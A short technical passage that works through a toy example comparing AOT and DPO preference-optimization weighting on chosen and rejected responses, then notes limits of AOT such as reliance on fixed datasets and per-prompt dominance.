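The sorted rewards are 1, 2, 3 and 5 for the chosen responses and 0, 1, 2 and 4 for the rejected ones. Every sorted gap is 1, so the chosen responses dominate, and AOT gives each matched pair a weight of 0.27. DPO gives the most weight to the fourth prompt, where the policy favors the rejected response. AOT therefore does less damage if that label is wrong, but does little to correct the policy's one wrong preference if the label is right.

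Both 2024 papers used fixed training datasets, and tests of either method over several rounds seem to be rare. AOT also makes chosen responses dominate rejected ones, which is not the same as making a new model dominate the old one. To get dominance on each prompt, a developer would need several responses to every prompt from both models, a score they trusted, and a loss that sorted each prompt's responses separately.
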